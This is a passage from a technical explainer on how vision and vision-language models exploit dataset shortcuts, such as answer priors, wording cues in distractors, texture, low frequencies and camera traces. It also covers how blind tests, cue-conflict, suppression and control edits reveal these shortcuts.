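| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

On yes/no questions alone, MCB's accuracy fell from 77.91% to 41.01%. Random guessing would get about half of these right, so MCB was favoring answers that were common in training, even though it also received the image. The test is harsh because nothing in the training set indicates that the answer frequencies will change.

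Researchers soon found ways to do well on VQA-CP without making better use of the image. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) points out that answers common in training are rare in the test and vice versa, and that most published methods exploited this reversal, often by favouring answers that were rare in training. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers also tuned their models on the test set. To check that a method still worked under ordinary conditions, they first retrained it on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and exploiting the reversal has less effect. One of the paper's baselines picks answers at random with the training frequencies inverted, and it beat the best published results on some types of question. A high VQA-CP score is therefore evidence of better use of the image only if the method did not rely on the reversal.

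### Answers that follow from the choices

The choices in a multiple-choice question can also reveal the right answer. Each puzzle in RAVEN, the dataset of matrix puzzles, offers eight candidates for the missing panel, so guessing scores 12.5%. Hu and colleagues found in 2020 that the candidates alone were enough to identify the right answer every time. This can happen, for example, if a program makes each wrong candidate by changing one property of the right one, because the right answer then has the most in common with the other candidates.

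In *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020) checked whether CoPINet, until then the best model on RAVEN, and their own model, SCL, had exploited the flaw. They tested both models with the puzzle's eight panels hidden, leaving only the candidate answers, and on Balanced-RAVEN, a version for which Hu and colleagues had made new candidates to remove the flaw.

| Model | RAVEN | RAVEN with the puzzle hidden | Balanced-RAVEN |
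| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 95.0% | 46.3% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 12.2% | 95.0% |

CoPINet and SCL scored almost the same on ordinary RAVEN, and both beat the 84.4% that people scored. With the puzzle hidden, CoPINet did better than with it in view, while SCL fell to chance. The models in the last column were both trained and tested on Balanced-RAVEN, so CoPINet's 46.3% reflects what it could learn without the shortcut. Other models had the same problem, including LEN, which scored 72.9% on RAVEN and 39.0% on the balanced version.

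SCL was immune because its structure rules out the shortcut, just as the convolutional network's structure prevented it from learning where the stars were. SCL makes eight copies of the grid, puts a different candidate in each, and scores each completed grid separately. Because it never compares the candidates before scoring them, it cannot pick out the one that resembles the rest.

Language models now write the wrong answer choices for many benchmarks, which can introduce cues that people do not notice. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines four-choice questions about which manoeuvre a particular road user made in a ten-second overhead video of traffic. Gemini 2.5 worded the right answer and wrote three wrong ones. The team made the right answer equally likely to appear in any position, and found no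 obvious giveaways when they read a sample of the questions.

In an ordinary blind test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.1% without the videos, 13 points above chance, and the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B got 29.6%, which suggested a modest problem. Kulgod and colleagues then trained an even smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the questions together with their videos, and its accuracy rose to 93.8%. When they blanked out the videos, it still got 91.9% on the questions that did not offer "not visible" as a choice, up from 23.4% before training. The model had learned to tell Gemini's right answers from its wrong ones by their wording, even though it had the videos during training. This fits the earlier finding that networks favour whichever predictive feature is easier to extract.

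To fix the dataset, they replaced the made-up wrong answers with correct answers from other videos. Blind accuracy after training fell to 27.9%, 2.9 points above chance. Accuracy with the videos also fell, to 75.7%, but it reached 92.1% when they also trained the vision part of the model and removed the answer choices from some early training examples. The videos therefore contained enough information to answer the questions. The experiment covers one small model and one task, so it does not show how common such strong cues are.

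Many benchmarks have no training set, so *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training on part of the test set instead. The designer splits the questions into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them without giving it the images, tests it the same way on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been tested. Each question then has a score for how easily a model can answer it from patterns in the benchmark, which helps the designer decide which questions to rewrite or drop. Despite the deliberately provocative title, the method is for auditing a benchmark before release, not for training models that people will use.

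### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Large VLMs can score highly on blind tests without any special training. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) also found in *Mirage* that the models often describe a nonexistent image while doing so. The researchers call this a mirage if the answer shows no sign of doubt.

To measure how often models produce mirages, researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without the images to models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also included an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence", which is common in evaluations, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

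Many of the details were specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five types of missing medical image, 200 times for each type. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. An answer like this could harm a patient whose photograph fails to upload.

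The 60% figure needs careful interpretation. GPT-5 sorted the answers and was told to look only for mentions of a missing image or signs of uncertainty, so a short, confident guess that described nothing would also count as a mirage. The models produced fewer mirages in their chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that researchers use, but stating that the message had an attachment brought the mirages back.

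Giving models an "unknown" option does not necessarily stop them from answering without the evidence. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added this option to yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. With no picture, six of their seven open models never chose "unknown", and the other chose it 11% of the time. One of the six, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose it for 81% of images obscured by heavy noise, so it was able to use the option.

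### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

This ratio exaggerates how much the models can work out from text, because it gives them credit for lucky guesses. Suppose that a model scores 60% with images and 45% without, on questions with four choices. The raw ratio is 45/60, or 75%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the fairer comparison is

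(blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) = (45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 57%.

The model keeps a little over half of its advantage over guessing. This is still a serious problem for the benchmark, but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 75% figure.

The correction makes a similar difference to the real results. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% blind and 61.5% with images, so the correction lowers its ratio from 71% to 57%. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% blind and 68.8% with images, so its ratio falls from 47% to 25%. Gemini-3-Pro's scores also conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, the blind score was larger than the improvement from adding images, since images added 36.7 points to its blind score of 32.1%.

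Questions can be written so that models score low without the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduced questions in several phrasings and tested six open models on them. On the basic phrasing, the models scored 40–69% with the images and 5–9% without them.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also ran the trained version of the blind test. They took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions held out from training, it outperformed every large multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The language model was released about nine months before ReXVQA,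 so its original training data is unlikely to have included the answers.

The model cannot read X-rays, but it had seen 100,000 examples of how this benchmark's questions and answers go together, and the radiologists presumably had not. A model can therefore beat radiologists on ReXVQA without any skill at radiology, so a high score there is poor evidence that a system is ready for a hospital. This result doesn't show that the large multimodal models got their scores the same way.

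### Omitting the image or asking for a guess

The wording of a blind test can change its result. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks with the images removed. They either left the removal unmentioned or told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher in 23 of the 30 subjects when the removal was unmentioned, and lower in 5.

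They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. That may be right, but the prompt asking for a guess also told the model to write down its reasons, which could account for some of the difference. Memory of the benchmark may also contribute. Naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that its training data included the dataset or something much like it. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who screen questions by asking models to guess will probably miss some that a model can answer without the image, so removing the image without telling the model is the better test.

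### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for filtering existing benchmarks. Every model being compared first answers all the questions without the images. The evaluator removes each question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the rest with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark and removes the questions it can answer.

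When run with three models and without the optional step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark. It left 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and Gemini-3-Pro's fell from 68.8% to 23.2%.

Many of the questions B-Clean removes were answered correctly by luck. If three models guess independently at random among five choices, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark that had no textual cues, and more if it used more models. Luck also inflates other counts of this kind. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) without the image. Leaving out one model gives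 a share between 38% and 46%, depending on the model.

The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that every model answered incorrectly without the image. A model that keeps its blind answer after seeing the image will get all of them wrong. That may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Such a score does not measure the model's true visual ability, and Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

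Comparisons between models are also unreliable when few questions remain. The paper reports that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro by about ten questions.

### What a blind score implies when the image is there

A model with a high blind score may still use the images when it has them. Suppose the answer to a question about an X-ray is usually "no". One model might answer "no" without the X-ray, then use the X-ray properly when given it and answer "no" again. Another might answer "no" both times without using the X-ray. The two models would get the same scores both with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues make the same reservation and do not claim that models never use images. A blind test also cannot show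 whether prior knowledge overrides an image that is present. Testing that requires images that contradict the model's prior knowledge.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open VLMs while the image was present. Nobody can directly observe whether an answer relied on the image, so they used the model's response without the image as a proxy. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model then gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict the label. To keep the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages, they used pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image that had received opposite labels.

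On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, linear probes on model activations were right 72–75% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers scored 59–62%, and guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contain some information about the label that the wording of the answers does not. On the other two benchmarks, the probes scored only 57–68%.

Another type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD. This high score is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the label depends on what the model wrote without the image and the probes had access to the activations from that run. The objection about the X-ray also applies to the label, since giving the same answer with and without the image does not prove that the model ignored the image when it was present.

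Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the other, it forms something like an internal picture of content that is not there and answers from that. They measure how much the text helps with

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?"),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer without an image. For the smaller of their two models, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Reading a VQA-RAD question without its scan typically made the right answer seem less likely, yet mirage-like answers were common there too, so they argue that textual cues cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect that reinforcement learning encourages both kinds by rewarding right answers however a model reaches them. If they are right, removing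 textual cues from benchmarks and training data will not get rid of all mirages. For now it is a hypothesis, as they say themselves, and testing it would mean altering the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

A blind score near chance shows that models need the image to do well on a benchmark, but they may not need much of it. Lan and colleagues tested seven models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. Without images, six of the models scored 50–51% and the other scored 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Blind scores were further above chance on A-OKVQA, a four-choice benchmark they also tested, at 38–51% where guessing gives 25%. On POPE, the models still scored 76–81% when three quarters of each picture was covered in black, compared with 94–98% on the full pictures.

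Lan and colleagues then took pictures that contained the object in question and blacked out only that object. The share of "yes" answers fell only from 96% to 90% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 93% to 75% for Qwen3-VL-4B. A black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove may still be recognisable as a glove, so they also blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, which lowered the shares to 74% and 44%. When they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that every right answer was "no", six models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. Some of the generator's edits may have been imperfect, but the models probably also relied on the rest of the scene, such as the baseball field around a glove. A model can therefore need the picture to answer correctly without using the object the question asks about.

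## Testing which image features a model relies on

Blacking out an object, as Lan and colleagues did, tests whether a model needs that part of the picture. Shape, texture and colour are harder to test because they share the same pixels, so covering one would cover the others too. Researchers mostly use one of two methods to test them.

Cue conflict combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The researcher makes many such images, records whether the model names the shape class, the texture class or something else, and calculates

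shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Texture bias is 1 minus shape bias. The calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape class nor the texture class, as *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) explains.

Suppression weakens one feature and leaves the others as intact as possible. The researcher measures the model's accuracy before and after a change to the images, such as converting them to greyscale, and calculates relative robustness from the two results. Repeating this for each feature shows which loss reduces accuracy most.

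The two methods can give different verdicts on the same model. Suppose that a classifier tells cats from elephants by computing

f = 3t + 2s,

where t is +1 for a cat's texture, −1 for an elephant's and 0 if the texture is missing, and s is the same for shape. It answers "cat" when f is positive and "elephant" when f is negative. A cat's shape with elephant skin gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the answer is "elephant", and the classifier will follow texture in every conflict. Its texture bias is 100%. But an ordinary cat still gives f = 2 without its texture and f = 3 without its shape, so suppressing either feature costs no accuracy at all. Cue conflict measures which feature wins when two disagree, while suppression measures which ones the model cannot do without.

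### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested the view, once held by many researchers, that convolutional networks recognise objects by building up increasingly complex representations of their shape. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a patch of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% probability. For a cat repainted with that skin, its top answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%).

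The full test set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of 16 shape categories with the same 16 texture categories, according to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*. In 80 of these images, the shape and texture come from the same category, so they don't conflict. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' texture bias ranged from 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their architecture, according to a later summary in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

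Geirhos and Michaelis also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain shape but little texture. Poor scores on these are hard to interpret, since a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing just because it looks so unlike a photograph. Cue-conflict images were meant to reduce this problem by keeping both a shape and a realistic surface.

They then used style transfer to repaint every image in the ImageNet training set in a randomly chosen style, creating Stylized-ImageNet. In this dataset, texture no longer predicts the label, but shape still does. Training on it raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture could therefore learn to follow shape when shape and texture conflict, and its preference for texture came at least partly from the training data.

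The paper's title also claims that more shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but this claim has held up less well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later findings that training on stylised images can improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape bias, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

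Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings but did recognise some silhouettes. They suspected that the networks were using local shape, such as the curve of an ear, but not the global shape that the parts form together. They took silhouettes that a network had classified correctly and scrambled the parts. The networks gave the same labels, whereas people's accuracy fell to 28%. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes the reverse test, which kept the overall silhouette but added tiny serrations along its edge. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people had no trouble with the altered images.

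### Is it texture or local shape?

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict images mix texture with other features. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with texture. In one image, a boat given the texture of a chair also contains recognisable pieces of chair. A network that relied on local shape could therefore score as texture-biased.

They also point out that the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only the outline of the object. This makes texture more available, much as enlarging the circle did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

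Their alternative is a suppression test with 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges sharp, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for a fifth of a second before choosing its category from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

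A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter reduced texture, 83% when large pieces of the image were shuffled, and only 28% when small pieces were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

| Viewer | Accuracy kept after shuffling the small pieces |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
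| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 65% |
| People | 76% |

Most of the improvement came from training, since the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture and ConvNeXtV2 did only slightly better than the second. Some newer designs, including ConvMixer and the EfficientNet and MobileNet families, still depended heavily on local shape. The models trained on images paired with text were the closest to people.

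Changing how ResNet-50 was trained more than doubled the accuracy it kept, and training it on stylised images reversed its preference in the cue-conflict test. Both results count against the argument in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) that texture bias is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. Neither result rules out Kayyam's narrower point that these networks are poor at combining parts into a whole, because a network can do well on both tests by using local contours more flexibly.

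The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks because the two changes differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each feature survived, on a scale where the original image scores 1. Filtering with nearly the same settings as in the main experiment left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling the small pieces left a shape score of only 0.18. A harsher filter might therefore have lowered the network's accuracy much further. However, harsher filters also damage shape. Gaussian blur reduced the texture score to 0.35 and the shape score to 0.66.

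Shuffling may also remove some texture. The photographs were 224 pixels wide and the small pieces about 37, so cutting them up breaks any coarser surface pattern, such as the patches on a giraffe. The team's texture scores would not reflect this loss because they are based on local variation and fine detail. The experiment gives good evidence that the basic ResNet-50 needs structures larger than 37 pixels, but whether all of those structures count as "shape" is partly a matter of definition.

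When Burgert and colleagues applied the method to other fields, they found that models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture. Relying on these features is not necessarily a shortcut. The colour of a stained tissue sample can be part of the evidence for a diagnosis, and an earlier paper they cite warns that making medical models rely more on shape may be counterproductive.

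### Recognising an outline

Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes a 2026 *iScience* study in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to produce black silhouettes, patches of texture such as fur with no visible outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. None of the networks matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and they did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only clue.

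This result is compatible with that of Burgert and colleagues because the two studies removed different features. Burgert and colleagues removed global shape and found that a basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, so it did not need global shape when local detail was present. Kato and colleagues removed nearly everything except global shape and found that networks made poor use of it. A network that relies on local shape would produce both results. People can recognise objects from local detail without the global arrangement, and also from an outline alone.

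The studies seem to disagree about which local features networks rely on. Südostschweiz attributes the networks' weakness to a preference for local details, surface patterns and textures, whereas Burgert and colleagues reject texture as the main local feature. Silhouettes cannot settle this because they remove both texture and the contours inside the object. They also look very different from the photographs most networks train on, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. Still, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an earlier experiment in which networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly.

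The usual texture bias figure can mislead because it leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. In the recent cue-conflict study *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, researchers put conflicting textures on objects that had an outline but no shading. Five of the best networks had an average texture bias of 44%, meaning they chose shape slightly more often than texture. But they named the shape correctly in only 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so nearly four in ten answers matched neither. When asked to name one or the other, people got the shape right in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The networks' main weakness in this test was that they often recognised neither feature.

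### Backgrounds and low frequencies

The same methods work for features other than shape and texture. For example, Waterbirds images that show a waterbird over land are a cue-conflict test, because the background is associated with the wrong label. Lan and colleagues used suppression by blacking out an object and leaving only its surroundings. Some backgrounds are linked even more directly to the label. Horse photographs in the Pascal VOC dataset often carry a source tag, and a network can learn to recognise the tag instead of the horse.

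A gradual change in brightness across a set of photographs is harder to spot than a tag, even for someone looking for it. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such features by splitting images into low frequencies (slow changes across the picture, such as shading) and high frequencies (fine detail). Their six main tasks included identifying fabrics, types of ground, and tissue types under a microscope. Most of the useful information in these tasks should be in fine, repeated patterns.

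Their procedure has two parts.

1. Convert every image to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, set some of the frequencies to zero and convert it back. Do this to both the training and the test images, then train a new network from scratch. Repeat with more and more frequencies removed.
2. Take a trained network and remove one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images only. The drop in accuracy shows how much the network depends on that band.

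In the second part, networks trained on ordinary images got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies. This reliance would not be a shortcut if the low frequencies were the most informative. But when Şirin and colleagues removed them and retrained the networks, accuracy on new images from the same source rose by as much as 10%, so the finer detail was more informative. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%, not far above the variation between training runs.

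A shortcut normally works on an in-distribution test, but this one lowered accuracy even there, as the 95% feature did in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Şirin and colleagues found the problem in convolutional networks and vision transformers of several sizes, and in some large pretrained models, including ones made for tissue images.

They also report that removing low frequencies raised accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. This figure probably overstates how much the networks' features improved. Artificial fog is mostly a low-frequency change, and the researchers removed low frequencies after adding the fog, so they also removed some of the fog.

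A test with real photographs avoids this difficulty. NICO++ contains pictures from 60 categories in six kinds of setting: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on four settings and tested them on a fifth. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another, and seven more combinations of settings showed similar behaviour. These gains suggest that the networks had learned something about the typical light or background of each category. However, low frequencies also contain an object's broad shape, so the test does not isolate the background.

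### Traces of cameras and compression

The camera and file format leave faint traces in a picture's pixels, though people would not normally consider them part of its content. Both can also correlate with what the picture shows. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use such traces to recognise objects.

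It is fairly easy to show that a network's internal representation contains information about an image's camera or compression setting. In one study, researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier to predict either one from its output. The classifier's success does not show that the network uses this information to recognise objects, so they added what amounts to a cue-conflict test. Each test image gets its label from the labelled images that the network represents as most similar. In one condition, only the images of the right class share the test image's JPEG compression. In the other, the images of the wrong classes share it. If compression had no effect on which images the network represents as similar, accuracy would be the same in both conditions. The difference in accuracy therefore measures how much compression interferes with recognition.

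Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, were more distractible than those pretrained on the usual 1,000-category version. Compression is also more closely associated with category in the larger dataset, with a Cramér's V of 0.067 versus 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

Their controlled experiment is much stronger evidence. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one at random to each ImageNet category, and recompressed all the training images. With probability p, an image got its category's setting; otherwise it got a random one. They then trained a new ResNet-50 for each value of p. At p = 0, the networks' representations contained almost no information about compression. As p rose, the networks encoded more of it and became more distractible. At high values of p, accuracy fell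 on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed the same way as the training set, as expected if the networks were using compression as a shortcut.

A network that learned to detect JPEG settings also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture, although these were unrelated to the artificial link. It seems to have become more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general. Checking for one known trace may therefore reveal sensitivity to others that nobody has thought to test.

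Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million LAION images in which the naturally occurring link between camera settings and topic was weaker than usual, typical or stronger than usual. Networks trained on the set with the strongest link were the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising objects.

The harm under ordinary conditions is less certain. In the JPEG experiment, accuracy on ordinary images fell noticeably only when the artificial link was much stronger than the natural one in ImageNet. But an average over all images can hide larger effects on a few categories, and a new hospital or factory may well use a single camera that was rare in the training data. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to both compression and cameras. The sensitivity can also be useful, and partly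 explains why some networks are good at detecting AI-generated images.

### Choosing a method

The better method depends on what is likely to change when the model is in use. Cue conflict reproduces cases where two familiar cues point to different answers, as when a landbird appears over water. Suppression is closer to cases where a cue disappears, as colour does with a night-vision camera.

In a cue-conflict test, a model can seem to ignore a feature that was only badly rendered. If style transfer blurs a cat's outline but copies elephant skin onto it perfectly, the model will answer "elephant", but that result is weak evidence of what it relies on in ordinary photographs. Testing each feature separately beforehand shows whether the model can recognise both. It also helps to report the share of answers that match neither class, because a high share may mean that the model is using a third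 feature that the experiment did not include.

A model may use a feature even if suppressing that feature lowers accuracy only slightly. The classifier with f = 3t + 2s uses both texture and shape but fails only when both are missing, so it helps to remove features together as well as one at a time. A large drop may occur just because the altered images are unlike the model's training images. Training a new model on altered images, as Şirin and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but it measures what a model could learn from the remaining information, which may differ from what the original model used.

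Most of these experiments concern models that assign one label to an image. In visual question answering, whether an image change is irrelevant depends on the question. Converting a picture to grey does not change the answer to "Is there a box between the spheres?", but it removes the evidence needed to answer "What colour is the box?" A drop in accuracy averaged over both questions could reflect a shortcut, proper use of colour, or both, so researchers need to separate the questions by the features they concern before running either test.

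## Editing images without changing the answer

An answer-preserving change, unlike suppression, keeps everything needed to answer the question. It is hard to ensure that the correct answer stays the same and that the model reacts to the new content rather than to traces of the editing.

### Building a test set

Researchers start with a question and list everything in the image that should not affect the answer. For "Is there a box between the spheres?" the list might include the box's colour, the floor's texture and whether a cone stands in the corner. Each edit should change only one of these, because if a new cone also casts a shadow over the box, either the cone or the shadow could have lowered the score.

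Some factors are hard to separate. A test that varies the number of distractors usually also varies their total area, because three objects tend to cover more of a picture than one. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?* with Idis, a dataset of photographs with added distractors. Their main set varies the number of objects. A separate set varies only the size, with a single object pasted in at 25%, 35% or 45% of the picture's width.

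Each edited image then has to be checked to confirm that the answer still holds. A program can do this for rendered scenes like those in CLEVR, even for arrangements that a trained adversary has found. Photographs and diagrams usually need human checkers. The checkers for Idis sent back 367 of 48,600 edited images, less than 1%. For Distract-Bench, a set of maths and general-knowledge problems, Sun and colleagues kept only 506 of 800. The difference is unsurprising, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph seldom changes what animal it shows, but an extra line in a geometry diagram can easily change the problem.

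Another approach leaves the original pixels unchanged. An expanded version of Idis includes mathematical diagrams with a blank strip added on the right, and the distractors appear only in that strip, so they cannot cover anything the solver needs. The wider picture may still affect how a model scales the diagram, so a version with an empty strip would be a useful comparison.

### Control edits

An image generator may redraw a whole picture to add one object, blurring small text or shifting a line. A drop in accuracy could then come from either the added object or the unintended changes. Images in Idis also differ in resolution. The original photographs are 224 pixels wide and the generated ones are 1,024, so a comparison between no distractors and one distractor also compares two resolutions.

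A control edit uses the same tool to make a similar change that lacks the property under test. In the most careful example, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) made two edited versions of each scan or colonoscopy image with a known lesion. In one, a program filled in the lesion to match its surroundings. In the control, the same program filled in an area of the same shape away from the lesion. Only erasing the lesion changes the right answer to "Is there a polyp in this image?"

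They count an answer as a denial if the model says the finding is absent or refers the case to someone else. Their measure is the evidence sensitivity gap,

ESG = Pr(denial | lesion erased) − Pr(denial | control edit).

A model scores 0 if it always answers "absent" or if it does so whenever it detects editing. Without the control, both kinds of model would appear to have noticed that the lesion was gone. On their validation images, Gurram and colleagues added a stricter control that fills in a ring around the intact lesion, in case a model reacts only to edits near the lesion.

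Nine commercial models scored between 0.269 and 0.470 and still reported the finding on 41–62% of the 219 images with the lesion erased. None reported it when given the same questions with a plain grey image, so the wording of the questions alone did not produce these answers.

Some of the answers may have been correct, because the program did not always remove the whole lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erasures without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted, the nine models together reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32–56%). The problem therefore remains when only the accepted erasures are counted, but automatic erasures need to be checked.

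The same idea works for distractors. For the red oval labelled "Five Cats", a suitable control would be an oval of the same size with a meaningless label, drawn by the same image generator in an empty part of the picture. The total drop then splits into two parts:

- editing effect = accuracy on originals − accuracy on control edits
- distractor effect = accuracy on control edits − accuracy with distractors

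If a model scores 80% on the originals, 77% on the controls and 72% with distractors, the distractors' meaning and placement account for 5 of the 8 lost points. The other 3 come from redrawing the picture and adding something red.

### Distract-Bench

Sun and colleagues released Distract-Bench in June 2026. Its 800 source problems come from MathVision and MathVista, two benchmarks of visual mathematics, and from the broader MMMU. A distractor had to meet three requirements, with a fourth that was optional:

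1. It carries an obvious meaning.
2. It is true and looks plausible in the picture.
3. It has no bearing on the question, so the right answer stays the same.
4. Optionally, it leads towards a dead end or a plausible wrong answer.

Annotators made 100 examples by hand and explained how each one might mislead a solver. For every remaining problem, GPT-5.5 described the image, looked up three similar examples and wrote a detailed instruction for the edit, which GPT-Image2 carried out. Human experts inspected every generated image and threw out any problem that broke a requirement.

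Although the requirement was optional, the prompt instructed GPT-5.5 to choose a different distractor if the first led to no definite wrong answer. An example in the prompt shows three touching circles with radii of 3, 2 and 1, and asks for the area of the triangle that joins their centres. The triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 5, so its area is 6. The distractor is a red 30° angle at the centre of the largest circle, with arms that point at neither of the other centres. A solver who mistakes it for an angle of the triangle will calculate ½ × 5 × 4 × sin 30° and answer 5.

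Sun and colleagues tested ten models, including five reasoning VLMs that other teams built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-8B has its own reasoning version.

| Model | Original images | With distractors | Relative robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
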